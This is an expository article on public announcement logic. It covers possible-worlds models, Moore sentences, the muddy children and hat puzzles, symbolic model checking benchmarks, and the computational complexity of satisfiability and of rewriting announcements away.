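# Why reasoning about what agents can learn from public announcements is hard to automate

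## Knowledge about knowledge, and what a public announcement changes

Epistemic logic is the branch of logic that deals with what agents know, where an agent can be a person, a player in a game or a program. Its statements cover plain facts ("it is raining"), knowledge of facts ("Anne knows that it is raining") and knowledge about knowledge ("Bill knows that Anne does not know whether it is raining"). Public announcement logic (PAL) adds one kind of event, in which somebody makes a true statement in front of everyone, everyone accepts it, and everyone can see that the others have received it too. PAL describes what each agent knows afterwards.

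One hoped-for use is in security, where a sender must inform a receiver over an open channel without revealing the secret to an eavesdropper who hears every message. A program that could find the right messages by itself would be useful. How well a program can do this depends on how much of the problem it is given and how much it has to find.

### Four possible worlds

*The Undecidability of Quantified Announcements* (Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and French, 2024) uses a standard small example with two agents, Anne and Bill, and two facts, p and q. To make this concrete, suppose each has applied for a different job and has just opened the letter with the answer. Let p be "Anne got her job" and q be "Bill got his". Anne knows whether p is true and Bill knows whether q is true. Neither has seen the other's letter, and all of this is plain to both.

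A possible world is one complete way things might be, as far as some agent can tell. Here there are four: *both* got their jobs, *only p* is true, *only q* is true, or *neither* is. Anne has read only her own letter, so she cannot tell *both* from *only p*, or *only q* from *neither*. Bill cannot tell *both* from *only q*, or *only p* from *neither*. A line in the picture joins two worlds that the named agent cannot tell apart.

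```
   both  ─── Anne ───  only p
    │                    │
   Bill                 Bill
    │                    │
  only q ─── Anne ───  neither
```

This is an epistemic model, which consists of a set of possible worlds, the facts true in each, and the worlds each agent cannot tell apart. It represents everything the two agents know, including what they know about each other's knowledge, at every level.

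The formula K_a φ means "agent a knows φ". It holds in a world if φ is true in every world that a cannot tell apart from that one. These include the world itself, so whatever an agent knows is true. In the world *both*, Anne cannot rule out *only p*. She knows p, because it is true in each of these worlds, but she does not know q, because it is false in *only p*.

The same rule applies to nested knowledge. In *both*, Anne knows "p or q" because she knows p, and Bill knows it because he knows q. But Anne does not know that Bill knows it. She cannot rule out *only p*, where Bill cannot rule out *neither*, and "p or q" is false in *neither*. So in *both*, K_b (p or q) is true but K_a K_b (p or q) is false.

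A statement φ is common knowledge if everyone knows φ, everyone knows that everyone knows φ, and so on without end. The finite test for this is whether φ is true in every world you can reach from the actual world by following lines for any number of steps, switching between agents' lines as needed. In the picture, every world can be reached from every other, so only statements true in all four worlds are common knowledge. "Anne knows whether p" is therefore common knowledge, but "p or q" is not, even when both agents know it.

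The definitions idealise agents by assuming that they know every logical consequence of what they know. The theory therefore describes what follows from people's information, whether or not a real person would work it out.

The same facts can also occur in more than one world. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* gives an example with two players who each hold a red card. Ann has told Bob the colour of her card, so he knows both colours, but she has not seen his. Bob then leaves his card face down on the table and goes out for a moment. When he returns, he cannot tell whether Ann peeked at it. Even if she did not, the epistemic model now needs two worlds with identical cards, which differ only in whether Ann knows the colour of Bob's.

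### What an announcement deletes

Suppose a friend who has read both letters tells Anne and Bill together, "At least one of you got the job." This is a public announcement of "p or q". It deletes every world where the statement was false, which here is just *neither*. The other worlds keep their facts and the lines between them. They form a chain in which Anne's line joins *only p* to *both*, and Bill's line joins *both* to *only q*. What Anne and Bill each learn depends on which world is the actual one.

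| Actual world | Anne, about q | Bill, about p | About each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| *only p* | learns nothing | learns that p is true | Anne cannot tell whether Bill has found out |
| *only q* | learns that q is true | learns nothing | Bill cannot tell whether Anne has found out |
| *both* | learns nothing | learns nothing | each now knows that the other knows "p or q" |

In the last row, both agents already knew what the friend told them, so neither learns a fact about the jobs, but their knowledge about each other changes. Anne gains K_a K_b (p or q), and "p or q" is now common knowledge. She also loses some knowledge. Before the announcement she knew that Bill did not know p, since he did not know it in any of the four worlds. Now she cannot rule out *only p*, the world where Bill would have just worked out that p is true. Bill still does not know p, but Anne no longer knows that he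 doesn't.

PAL writes [ψ]φ for "after ψ is truthfully announced, φ holds". The formula is true in a world if ψ is false there, or if φ is true there once every world where ψ was false has been removed. The first condition is a convention, since PAL covers only true announcements. [ψ]φ differs from "if ψ then φ" because ψ is evaluated in the original epistemic model and φ in the reduced one. *Muddy Waters* (2025) gives the simplest example: [p]K_a p holds in every world of every epistemic model, but "if p then a knows p" fails wherever p is true and a does not know it.

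Who is speaking also matters. If Anne, rather than the friend, says "at least one of us got the job", Bill learns more. She has seen only her own letter, so she can know this only if p is true. Logicians therefore treat an honest statement of φ by an agent a as the public announcement of K_a φ. Here that announcement deletes *only q* as well as *neither*, so Bill learns p whatever was in his own letter.

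Jan Plaza introduced this logic at a conference poster session in 1989, and *Synthese* reprinted the paper, *Logics of public communications*, in 2007. Few people noticed it for about ten years. Gerbrandy and Groeneveld independently developed a similar system in *Reasoning about Information Change* (1997), which allows false announcements and messages to only some of the agents. Its updates cut the links to worlds where the announcement is false instead of deleting those worlds, so the actual world survives even when the speaker is wrong. The usual form of PAL follows Plaza.

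### Announcing a truth can make it false

A program that keeps a list of known sentences and adds each announcement to it runs into trouble with sentences of the form "p is true and Anne does not know it". G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to assert such a sentence about oneself, Wittgenstein named the puzzle Moore's paradox, and Jaakko Hintikka brought it into epistemic logic. *Eventual and Strong Eventual Notions in Public Announcements* (Yamada, 2026) recounts this history.

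Anne has read the letter about p, so in the job example the sentence has to be about q: "Bill got his job and Anne does not know it." Of the original four worlds, the sentence is true in *both* and *only q*, so announcing it leaves only those two. Since q is true in each, Anne now knows q, and the second half of the sentence has become false in every remaining world. The sentence was still true when it was announced, and Bill could have announced it himself, knowing it to be true.

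Anne cannot come to know the sentence in any other way either. If she knew it, she would know q and also know that she does not know q. Since what an agent knows is true, she would then both know q and not know q, which is impossible.

A program with a list therefore adds "Anne does not know q" just as this becomes false, and it keeps older entries that are no longer true, such as "Anne knows that Bill does not know p" after the friend's remark. The safe procedure is to update the whole epistemic model. *Properties of Public Announcements as Operators* (2026) defines an announcement this way, as an operation that takes one epistemic model and returns another.

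Sentences that are only about knowledge can behave in the same way. Plaza's example has the same structure as the three worlds left by the friend's announcement. Suppose that after the friend has spoken, Anne adds: "I know that Bill does not know whether I got my job." This is true only in *only q*, because in the other two worlds she considers *only p* possible, and there Bill does know. Her remark therefore leaves a single world, Bill learns that she did not get the job, and the remark is no longer true.

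The order of announcements matters for the same reason, and Plaza lists the law that two announcements can be swapped among those that fail. Someone can truthfully announce "Bill got his job and Anne does not know it" and then "Bill got his job". In the reverse order, the second announcement is false because Anne has already learned from the first that Bill got his job.

Logicians call a sentence successful if it always remains true after its own announcement. Plain facts are successful, and so is "Anne knows p". With only one agent, a rule identifies the successful sentences by their form. *True Lies* (2016) reports that no such rule was known for several agents. A program can still test any single sentence, because "does ψ hold after every true announcement of ψ?" can be expressed in PAL, and a program can answer any question in PAL, though sometimes slowly.

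### Three questions for a program

The easiest task to automate is model checking, which means determining whether a formula is true in a given world of a given epistemic model. The program works through the formula from the inside out, marking the worlds where each part is true and deleting worlds when it reaches an announcement. According to results collected in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016), this takes polynomial time for PAL, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. But the input includes the epistemic model, which can be enormous. Thirty independent yes-or-no facts give more than a billion worlds.

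In the satisfiability problem, the program receives only a formula and has to decide whether it is true somewhere in at least one epistemic model. "Anne knows that q is true and that she does not know it" is unsatisfiable, for the reason already given. Questions about whether one formula follows from another are also satisfiability problems, because φ follows from ψ exactly when "ψ and not φ" is unsatisfiable.

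For PAL, satisfiability is NP-complete with one agent and PSPACE-complete with several. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows at most like a fixed power of the input's length. For example, filling in a Sudoku grid may be hard, but checking a full one is easy. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. A polynomial-time program for any one of them would yield one for all the others, and nobody has found one. PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. For example, a program can decide whether one player can force a win in a board game by following one line of play at a time and reusing its memory, though there may be exponentially many lines. The PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in PSPACE. They are at least as hard as anything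 in NP, and most researchers believe they are harder.

As Lerouvillois and Straßburger (2026) note in *Going Deep Inside Public Announcement Logic*, PAL has the same complexity as epistemic logic without announcements, so announcements cause none of this difficulty. Common knowledge does add complexity, making satisfiability EXPTIME-complete, which means that every correct program needs exponential time on some inputs. These complexity classes describe the worst case as formulas grow longer, so a particular formula may be easy.

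The third question is whether any announcement would bring about a given result. In the four-world example, with *both* as the actual world, suppose we want an announcement after which Anne knows q but Bill does not know that she does. A true announcement has to keep *both* and may delete any combination of the other three worlds, which makes eight possibilities. As Ågotnes and colleagues point out, some sentence corresponds to each. The only one that works is deleting just *only p*, which "if Anne got her job, Bill got his" does. Anne knows she got her job, so she concludes that q is true. Bill still considers it possible that she didn't get hers, in which case she would have learned nothing from the announcement.

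Given a finite epistemic model, a program can always answer such a question by trying the possible deletions. If no such model is given and there are two or more agents, the question is undecidable, meaning that no program gives the right yes-or-no answer on every input, however much time or memory it has. A program may still answer many inputs correctly, but any program that never gives a wrong answer will run forever or give up on some inputs.

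The cases that show where automation gets hard differ in which inputs the program lacks. In the muddy children puzzle, where children work out from a parent's repeated question whether their own foreheads are dirty, the program has every input and only has to delete the ruled-out possibilities in order. When it must prove what follows from an announcement, for one agent or for two, it has the sentences but no specific situation. In the Russian cards problem, it has the deal of the cards and the goal, but must find an announcement that informs one player and leaves another ignorant.

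In satisfiability for arbitrary announcements, the program is given neither the situation nor the announcement. Both are also missing in versions that restrict or extend the available announcements, and when the agents make the announcements themselves, though the search then covers only statements that the speakers know to be true. In planning with partly private messages, the program is given a starting situation, a set of possible events and a goal, and has to find a sequence of events whose length is not fixed in advance. A language model given a muddy-children puzzle has the whole story as text and has to work out the situation itself.

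## The muddy children: following announcements that are given

In a group of children, a few have mud on their foreheads. Each child can see the others' foreheads but not their own. Their father tells them that at least one of them is muddy. He then repeatedly asks whether they know if they are muddy, and each time they all answer truthfully and simultaneously. For a while everybody says "I don't know". Then all the muddy children say in the same round that they know.

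Riddles of this kind have appeared in puzzle books since at least the 1930s, and the short history in *Muddy Waters* (van Ditmarsch, 2025) traces their roots to the early nineteenth century. In a version that the mathematician J. E. Littlewood published in 1953, the characters are three ladies on a train. Logicians later made the muddy children a standard example, and people who write software for epistemic logic use the puzzle to measure how fast their programs run.

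### Three children, two of them muddy

He, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Continuation*, work through a case in which Alice and Bob are muddy and Carol is clean. Three letters describe a world, for Alice, Bob and Carol in that order, with M for muddy and C for clean. The actual world is MMC. There are eight worlds, sorted here by the number of muddy children:

```
3 muddy            MMM
2 muddy     MMC    MCM    CMM
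1 muddy     MCC    CMC    CCM
0 muddy            CCC
```

Alice cannot tell apart two worlds that differ only in the first letter. The same is true of Bob for the second letter and Carol for the third.

| After | Worlds left | Alice considers possible | Bob considers possible | Carol considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the start | 8 | MMC, CMC | MMC, MCC | MMC, MMM |
| the father's remark | 7 | MMC, CMC | MMC, MCC | MMC, MMM |
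| three answers of "I don't know" | 4 | MMC | MMC | MMC, MMM |
| Alice and Bob say they know, Carol says she doesn't | 1 | MMC | MMC | MMC |

The father's remark deletes CCC. The first round of answers then deletes the row of worlds with one muddy child. In CMC, for example, Bob would see two clean faces and know that he was muddy. He says he doesn't know, so CMC is not the actual world. Alice can then conclude that she is muddy, because CMC was the only world she considered possible in which she was clean. "I don't know" is informative whenever the speaker would have known in some remaining world.

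In the second round Alice and Bob say that they are muddy. Until then Carol considers MMM possible, but in MMM all three children would still have been unsure, so she learns from their answers that she is clean.

The puzzle depends on the children answering together. He and colleagues write the first three answers as separate turns but treat them as one step that reduces seven worlds to four. If Alice spoke first, her "I don't know" alone would delete MCC. Bob would then know that he was muddy and could not truthfully say "I don't know."

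### What the father's remark adds

The first two rows of the table are the same for every child. All three could already see mud, so the father told nobody anything new about anyone's forehead. But if he had kept quiet, the children would have kept saying "I don't know" forever. Every child is unsure in each of the eight worlds, so "nobody knows" is true in all of them and announcing it eliminates none of them.

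The remark changes what the children know about each other's knowledge. Before it, Alice could not rule out CMC, and in CMC Bob could not rule out CCC. So Bob knew that somebody was muddy, but Alice did not know that he knew. Each line connects worlds that differ in one child's forehead, so it takes k steps to get from a world with k muddy children to the world where all are clean. With k muddy children, "somebody is muddy" therefore holds under any k−1 nested knowledge operators and fails under some string of k. With a hundred muddy children, for example, "I know that you know that she knows" holds to 99 levels but can fail at the hundredth. The remark deletes the all-clean world, which makes "somebody is muddy" common knowledge, so it holds at every level.

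Van Ditmarsch points out that with three children, deleting any one world is enough for all of them to eventually learn whether they are muddy, so the father could also open with "not all of you are muddy". A more informative remark can leave a child unable to find out. If the father says "Bob or Carol is muddy", he deletes MCC as well as CCC. Bob sees that Carol is clean and knows at once that he is muddy, and from his answer Carol learns that she is clean. But Alice cannot rule out either MMC or CMC, however many rounds of answers follow.

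A logician can treat a round of answers as one announcement, "nobody knows" or "somebody knows", or as a report of which children know. In the usual puzzle the two give the same result. But suppose the father's remark had left only CCC, MCC and MMC, and the actual world is MMC. At least one child knows in each of these worlds, so "somebody knows" rules none of them out and Bob never finds out whether he is muddy. If each child answers individually, Alice's "I know" tells him, since in MCC she would have been unsure. Van Ditmarsch writes that this came as something of a surprise after years of teaching the puzzle.

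The usual telling also leaves a lot unstated, such as that the children are honest and reason perfectly, and that they all know this about one another. Eckhardt and Pym (2024), in *Inferentialist Public Announcement Logic*, define meaning by rules of inference instead of possible worlds, and find that they have to write out every piece of information a child uses. In the possible-worlds approach, whoever draws the lines between worlds builds that information in without stating it.

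### The general count

Each round of silence deletes the lowest row that is left. Suppose that every world with fewer than m muddy children has gone. In a world with exactly m, each muddy child sees m−1 others and could only be clean in a world that has already gone, so that child knows. If nobody knows, all the worlds with exactly m muddy children go too. With n children, the number of worlds left after the father's remark and j rounds of silence is therefore

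2^n − [C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,j)]

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to pick i children out of n. For ten children this gives 1023 worlds after the remark, 1013 after one round of silence and 968 after two. If all ten are muddy, the numbers continue 848, 638, 386, 176, 56, 11, 1.

*Symbolic Synthesis of Knowledge-based Program Implementations with Synchronous Semantics* (2013) gives the matching rule for behaviour. If k of the n children are muddy, everyone answers "no" before round k. In round k, the muddy children answer "yes" and the clean ones answer "no". From round k+1 on, everyone answers "yes". The children give the same answers in a variant where they forget earlier observations but know which round it is.

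A program that checks one group size at a time can never establish the rule for all sizes. *Tool support for reasoning in display calculi* (Balco, Frittella and colleagues, 2016) uses Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove the rule by induction for any number of muddy children.

### Too many worlds to list

Model checking takes time polynomial in the size of the epistemic model, but that size doubles with each added child, so the time grows exponentially with the number of children. The model has 1,024 worlds for ten children, about a million for twenty, and about 1.1 trillion for forty.

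In the muddy children puzzle, every child sees all the others, so it matters only how many children are muddy, not which ones. The program can therefore store the n+1 possible totals and the n possible numbers of muddy faces a child might see (0 to n−1), which makes 2n+1 items instead of 2^n worlds. A child who sees two muddy faces doesn't know whether the total is two or three until the answers rule one of them out.

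van Benthem, van Eijck and colleagues (2016), in *Symbolic Model Checking for Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, implemented this and found it very fast, but it works for little else. The names of the children are gone, so a program can express "all the muddy children know their own state" but not "Alice knows that Bob knows". The shortcut also fails if each child sees only some of the others. For another puzzle somebody has to invent another shortcut.

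Symbolic model checking is the general method. The program stores a description that picks out the worlds instead of listing them. In the example file for *SMCDEL*, the symbolic checker that van Benthem and colleagues built, the three-child puzzle takes a few lines. They define three yes-or-no variables, one for each forehead; a "law" that every world must satisfy, which at first rules nothing out; and, for each child, a list of the variables that child can see. An announcement adds a condition to the law.

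The father's remark is already a plain condition on foreheads, but the program has to translate "nobody knows" into one. Just after the father speaks, the law is "Alice, Bob or Carol is muddy". Alice cannot see her own forehead, so she knows that it is muddy only if the law would be false with her forehead clean, which happens exactly when Bob and Carol are both clean. She cannot know that she is clean, because the law is satisfied whenever she is muddy. The same reasoning for Bob and Carol turns "nobody knows" into "in every pair of children at least one is muddy", which means that at least two of the three are. If all three are muddy, nobody knows in the next round either, but against the new law the same sentence translates into a different condition, "all three are muddy".

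To keep the law short, the program stores it as a decision diagram, a flow chart that tests one variable at a time, always in the same order, and ends in "allowed" or "ruled out". The program merges identical parts of the chart and skips any test whose result makes no difference. The chart for "at least two of three are muddy" has only four tests, with one for Alice, one for Bob after each result for Alice, and a shared one for Carol. In general, the chart needs at most one test of each child for each possible number of muddy children counted so far. Van Benthem and colleagues put the largest diagram at about (n/2)² tests, which is around 400 for forty children, compared with 1.1 trillion worlds.

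They timed SMCDEL on an ordinary desktop processor with 4 GB of memory. For the muddy children, it had to find and verify how many announcements of "nobody knows" it takes before n muddy children do know, which is n−1. They also ran the dining cryptographers, in which a group at a restaurant wants to learn whether one of them paid the bill, but not which one, and Sum and Product, in which one player hears the sum of two numbers, another hears their product, and each works out the numbers from what the other says about not knowing them.

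| Puzzle | Size | SMCDEL | Other program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muddy children | 40, all muddy | under 1 second | DEMO-S5, which lists every world, soon becomes too slow to use |
| Dining cryptographers | 40 diners | 0.07 seconds | MCMAS, a checker for logics of time and knowledge: about 5 seconds |
| Sum and Product | sums up to 100 | under 2 seconds | DEMO-S5: under 1 second |

The MCMAS time comes from an earlier publication, so it may have been measured on a different machine. SMCDEL was slower on Sum and Product, probably because decision diagrams for multiplication tend to be large, and the program spent most of its time building the first law.

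Van Benthem and colleagues also tested SMCDEL on the muddy children by giving it the full list of worlds, which it converted into a law before checking anything. This was slower than DEMO-S5 for small groups and only slightly faster from nine children on. Most of the time goes into producing the list, so a fast program has to avoid writing it out.

The rule for skipping questions can also vary. *Exploiting Asymmetry in Logic Puzzles* (Miedema and Gattinger, 2023) compares the usual diagrams with ones that leave out, for instance, variables that have to be false. For 5 to 40 muddy children, one variant was smallest at the start, when the law is "at least one is muddy", and a different one was smallest at the end, when it is "all are muddy". On average over the whole puzzle, neither was smaller than the usual diagrams with a standard space-saving trick added.

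No choice of diagram removes the difficulty in general. *Comparing State-Representations for DEL Model Checking* (Behnke, Gattinger and colleagues, 2025) proves that model checking from these short descriptions is PSPACE-complete, even for formulas without any announcement. When the worlds are listed, model checking takes polynomial time, but that is relative to a far longer input. To evaluate "Alice knows", a program has to consider every combination of the variables she cannot see. A formula that alternates "Alice knows" with "Bob considers it possible" works like a game between two players who take turns setting variables.

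Behnke and colleagues describe two ways to handle this. A program can go through the combinations one at a time, which takes little memory but exponential time. SMCDEL instead builds diagrams, which is usually fast but can take exponential memory. Their example amounts to a father of n pairs of twins who says "in at least one pair, both are muddy". If the diagram tests the first twin of every pair before any second twin, it needs a separate branch for each pattern of results, and at least 2^(n+1) tests in all. For twenty pairs, this short announcement requires over two million tests. Testing each pair together would have kept the diagram small.

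### How deep the children have to think

A program repeats the same shallow step in every round, but the children's reasoning gets deeper with each additional muddy child. With one muddy child, that child only has to look around. With two, Alice has to work out what Bob would know if she were clean. With three, she has to work out what Bob would know about what Carol would know, and with k muddy children the knowledge operators are nested about k deep. Ordinary epistemic logic puts no limit on the depth of nesting.

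In *Depth-bounded Epistemic Logic*, Arthaud and Rinard (2023) give every agent a depth, a whole number that can differ from world to world. An agent knows a formula only if the formula is true in every world the agent considers possible and its modal depth is no greater than the agent's depth. Agents may be unsure of one another's depth and of their own.

After taking in an announcement of modal depth d, an agent has d less depth for everything afterwards. "At least one of you is muddy" has depth 0, so it uses none, while "nobody knows whether they are muddy" has depth 1. With k muddy children there are k−1 rounds of silence, so a muddy child needs a depth of at least k−1 to work out that they are muddy. Arthaud and Rinard prove that this depth is necessary, and that the child must also know that they have it.

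With k muddy children, depth k−1 is not sufficient for a muddy child to work out that she is muddy, because she learns from another child's "I don't know" only if that child could have answered differently. Suppose that Alice, Bob and Carol are all muddy and Alice can think two levels deep. In the second round she reasons that if she were clean, Bob and Carol would by now know that they were muddy. But if she thinks that neither of them can draw conclusions from the first round of answers, she learns nothing when they say "I don't know" again. Arthaud and Rinard prove that it is sufficient for the child to have depth k−1 and know it, to know of another child with depth at least k−2, to know that this child knows of a suitable third, and so on down.

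An agent may also be too shallow to take in an announcement. The definition then keeps two versions of the situation, one where the announcement has happened and one where it has not, and the shallow agent cannot tell them apart. The seven worlds after the father's remark become eleven after the first silence, the old seven plus the four where "nobody knows" was true. So with bounded agents an announcement makes the epistemic model bigger. The other agents may also no longer be sure what the shallow one has failed to learn. Arthaud and Rinard also tried two simpler definitions, but in one an announcement could make agents forget everything they knew, and in the other shallow agents could learn what deeper agents had learned from an announcement the shallow agents had missed.

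### An announcement about its own consequences

*Muddy Waters* is about an opening announcement that is harder to check against each world than the father's remark. The announcement comes from a riddle Gerhard Woeginger wrote for a Berlin mathematics centre's Advent calendar in 2013. Santa puts coloured hats on 126 gnomes, who see every hat but their own and don't know which colours there are. A bell rings repeatedly, and at each ring the gnomes who know their own colour leave. Before the first ring, Santa tells them he has chosen the colours so that each of them can work out their own during the game.

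Van Ditmarsch works out what Santa's promise that everyone will succeed implies about the hats. A gnome with a unique colour would see no other hat of that colour and could not tell it from any other colour missing from the room, however often the bell rang. Every colour in the room must therefore occur at least twice. This condition is also enough for everyone to succeed, so Santa's announcement gives the gnomes exactly this information.

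From there the game runs much like the muddy children. With 2 white hats, 2 black and 8 rose, a gnome who sees only one white hat at the first ring must be wearing the other. The same goes for black, so those four leave. The rose gnomes leave at the second ring, because if one of them had been wearing white, the two white gnomes would each have seen two white hats and stayed. If there are also 10 pink and 10 yellow hats, the rose gnomes can leave only at ring 7, and the pink and yellow ones at ring 9.

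PAL evaluates an announcement in the current epistemic model and then deletes the worlds where it is false. The first step is difficult for a program because the truth of Santa's sentence depends on what the gnomes will learn from hearing it. The sentence therefore describes a set of worlds by what happens after all other worlds are deleted. More than one set can fit such a description. If the father had told three children only "you will all be able to work it out", deleting any one of the eight worlds would fit.

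Santa's version does better because he mentions no particular colour, so the answer should not change if the colours swap places. Van Ditmarsch checks this for three gnomes and four colours, which gives 64 worlds. Only one set of worlds, the four in which all three hats match, is unaffected by every such swap, lets everyone find out, and is as large as possible. A program that tried every set of worlds would have to check 2^64 sets, about 18 billion billion. Van Ditmarsch instead replaces Santa's sentence with "no gnome has a unique colour", which PAL can express directly, and then treats the original in an extension of PAL with an operator for self-referring definitions. In that extension, some definitions have no solution, and it is harder than in ordinary modal logic to tell from a formula's shape whether a solution exists.

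## One agent or two: proving what follows from an announcement

In the muddy children puzzle, the program starts from a description of the possible worlds, but in the satisfiability problem it has only a formula, such as "p is false, somebody truthfully announces 'p or q', and Anne still does not know q". This formula is false in every world of the job example, because Anne has read her own letter there. It is still satisfiable, because it is true in a world of another epistemic model, in which she has not read the letter.

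There are infinitely many epistemic models, so a program that tried them one by one could find a model that satisfies a formula but could never establish that none exists. To do that, it needs a guarantee that a limited search is enough. This guarantee is much stronger for one agent than for two.

### Why one agent is easy

Suppose Anne is the only agent. In every world she cannot tell apart from the actual one, she would consider the same worlds possible. "Anne knows p" is therefore true in all of these worlds or in none. So if she knows p, she knows that she knows it, and if she doesn't, she knows that too. In symbols, KKp is equivalent to Kp, and K¬Kp is equivalent to ¬Kp.

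Mixed formulas simplify in the same way. In K(p or Kq), the inner Kq has a single truth value across the group. If it is true, the whole formula is true, and if it is false, only Kp is left, so the formula is equivalent to "Kp or Kq". Repeating this step turns any one-agent formula into one of modal depth 1 or less. The resulting normal form is a list of alternatives, each combining plain facts, things the agent knows and things the agent considers possible. Holliday and Icard, in *Moorean Phenomena in Epistemic Logic* (2010), trace it to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap.

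With a single fact p, this leaves only four situations that a formula can distinguish:

- p is true and Anne knows it
- p is true and Anne does not know it
- p is false and Anne knows that it is false
- p is false and Anne does not know that it is false

Two formulas are equivalent if they are true in the same situations. A formula about p can be true or false in each of the four situations, so there are 2^4 = 16 non-equivalent formulas about p, no matter how long the formulas are. Two facts give 32 situations and about 4.3 billion non-equivalent formulas, and three facts give 1,024 situations. Both numbers grow very fast as facts are added, but they stay finite.

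A program does not have to go through all the situations. Suppose a formula without announcements is true in some world. It is enough to keep that world and, for every false part of the form "Anne knows ψ", one world in her group where ψ is false. Every part of the formula has the same truth value in these worlds as before. A satisfiable formula with ten knowledge operators therefore needs at most eleven worlds. A program can quickly check this small epistemic model as proof that the formula is satisfiable, so the problem is in NP. It is NP-complete because it includes the satisfiability of formulas with no knowledge operators, the standard NP-complete problem.

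### Two agents: levels that never collapse

Now suppose Anne emails Bill, and emails sometimes get lost. Bill's computer confirms each email that arrives, Anne's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message goes missing. Let p be "Bill received Anne's first email", and let world n be the one where exactly n messages arrived.

```
0 ── Anne ── 1 ── Bill ── 2 ── Anne ── 3 ── Bill ── 4 ── ...
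```

Anne cannot tell world 0 from world 1, because she gets no confirmation in either. Bill cannot tell world 1 from world 2, because he does not know whether his confirmation arrived. The fact p is false only in world 0.

Anne knows p in world 2 but not in world 1. Bill knows that Anne knows p in world 3 but not in world 2, and Anne knows that Bill knows that she knows p in world 4 but not in world 3. Each extra message adds one more level of knowledge. Two agents and one fact are therefore enough to produce infinitely many non-equivalent formulas: K_a p, K_b K_a p, K_a K_b K_a p and so on.

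A limited search is still possible, because a formula of modal depth d depends only on worlds within d steps of the actual one. But there can be exponentially many such worlds. A fairly short formula can require Anne to consider both p1 and its negation possible, Bill to consider both p2 and its negation possible in each of those cases, and so on with the agents alternating. After n steps the epistemic model has branched into all 2^n combinations. This cannot happen with one agent, because nested "knows" operators reduce to a single level and each false "knows" statement needs only one world as a counterexample.

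A full epistemic model may therefore be too long to serve as a short proof. A program can instead check one branch at a time and reuse its memory, and satisfiability for two or more agents is PSPACE-complete. The one-agent collapse also helps when formulas can mention unspecified announcements. Ågotnes and colleagues note that arbitrary public announcement logic (APAL), which can express that some true announcement would make a formula true, is decidable for one agent.

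### Removing the announcements

These arguments concern formulas without announcements. Plaza showed in 1989 that a program can rewrite any PAL formula into such a formula, using equivalences called reduction axioms. Lerouvillois and Poggiolesi (2025), in *Dynamic Hypersequents for Public Announcement Logic*, list five of them, where the arrow means "if … then":

| Formula | Equivalent | Reason |
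|---|---|---|
| [φ]p | φ → p | An announcement does not change plain facts |
| [φ]¬ψ | φ → ¬[φ]ψ | A true announcement has exactly one result |
| [φ](ψ and χ) | [φ]ψ and [φ]χ | Both parts must hold afterwards |
| [φ]K_a ψ | φ → K_a [φ]ψ | Anne will know ψ if she already knows that the announcement would make ψ hold |
| [φ][ψ]χ | [φ and [φ]ψ]χ | Two announcements in a row amount to one |

Take the friend who tells Anne and Bill that at least one of them got the job. The formula [p or q]K_a q means "after this announcement, Anne knows that Bill got his job". The knowledge axiom and then the axiom for plain facts give:

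1. [p or q]K_a q
2. (p or q) → K_a [p or q]q
3. (p or q) → K_a ((p or q) → q)

The part "(p or q) → q" is false only when p is true and q is false, so line 3 simplifies to (p or q) → K_a (p → q). A program can evaluate this using only the situation before the friend speaks. If only Bill got his job, Anne knows that p is false, so she knows "if p then q" and will learn q from the announcement. If both got their jobs, she cannot rule out that only she did, so she will not learn q.

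The knowledge axiom has [φ]ψ after K_a, rather than φ → ψ, because the announcement can change whether ψ is true. Let q be "Bill got his job" and φ be "q, and Anne does not know q". Suppose φ is announced, and ask whether Anne then knows that she does not know q. Using φ → ψ would give the answer "yes", because ¬K_a q is part of φ and so K_a (φ → ¬K_a q) always holds. The actual axiom requires Anne to know [φ]¬K_a q. Announcing φ always teaches her q, so [φ]¬K_a q holds only where φ is false and cannot be truthfully announced. The whole formula therefore becomes φ → K_a ¬φ, which is false wherever φ is true, so the answer is correctly "no".

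Applying the axioms repeatedly moves each announcement further inside the formula, or merges it with another, until it reaches a plain fact and disappears. Every PAL formula therefore has an equivalent in epistemic logic, so any program for epistemic logic can in principle answer every question in PAL.

### What the rewriting costs

Applying the axiom for negation or knowledge adds another copy of the announced formula, and the copies multiply when announcements follow one another. Lutz (2006), in *Complexity and Succinctness of Public Announcement Logic*, gives the example [p1][p2]…[pk]q. The standard rewriting turns this into a formula of length exponential in k, although it is equivalent to "if p1, then if p2, …, then q", whose length is proportional to k.

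Lutz gives a better translation that finds the short version here, but proves that no translation can always avoid exponential growth. The proof uses two agents and a list of PAL formulas whose shortest equivalents without announcements at least double in length at each step. It doesn't carry over to epistemic models, though, because the formulas are built from "Anne considers at least one world possible". That can be false in the general structures the proof covers, but it is always true in an epistemic model, where an agent never rules out the actual world. Lutz left the case of epistemic models open. Kooi and co-authors later settled it for more than three agents, using a two-player game in which the length of play corresponds to the size of a formula.

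So a program that removes the announcements first may have to write down an exponentially long formula. Lutz avoids this by giving names to intermediate results. For [p or q]K_a q, the program introduces three new facts, x, y and z, and defines them:

- x ↔ q
- y ↔ K_a ((p or q) → x)
- z ↔ ((p or q) → y)

Here x stands for "q holds after the announcement", y for "Anne knows q after the announcement" and z for the original formula. The program then checks whether z can be true while all three definitions hold. The new formula is satisfiable exactly when the old one is, though the two are not equivalent, since the new one mentions new facts. It also stays short, because although the full translation reaches the same intermediate results exponentially often, the number of different ones is no greater than the length of the original formula.

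The definitions have to hold in every relevant world. With one agent, the program puts a single K in front of each definition, and the result is at most quadratically longer than the original formula. With several agents, no single agent's K covers all these worlds, so Lutz uses the operator "everybody knows", repeated as many times as the formula's modal depth. Writing this out as "Anne knows and Bill knows" would double the length with every repetition. The program therefore keeps "everybody knows" as one symbol, which leaves satisfiability PSPACE-complete. Announcements thus do not raise the complexity, even though PAL can express some things with exponentially shorter formulas.

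Announcements cannot always be rewritten away when formulas can also express common knowledge. For example, no formula built only from facts, knowledge and common knowledge is equivalent to "after p is announced, it is not common knowledge that q is false". Lutz instead translates formulas with announcements and common knowledge into a richer logic designed for reasoning about programs, which gives the EXPTIME-completeness mentioned earlier.

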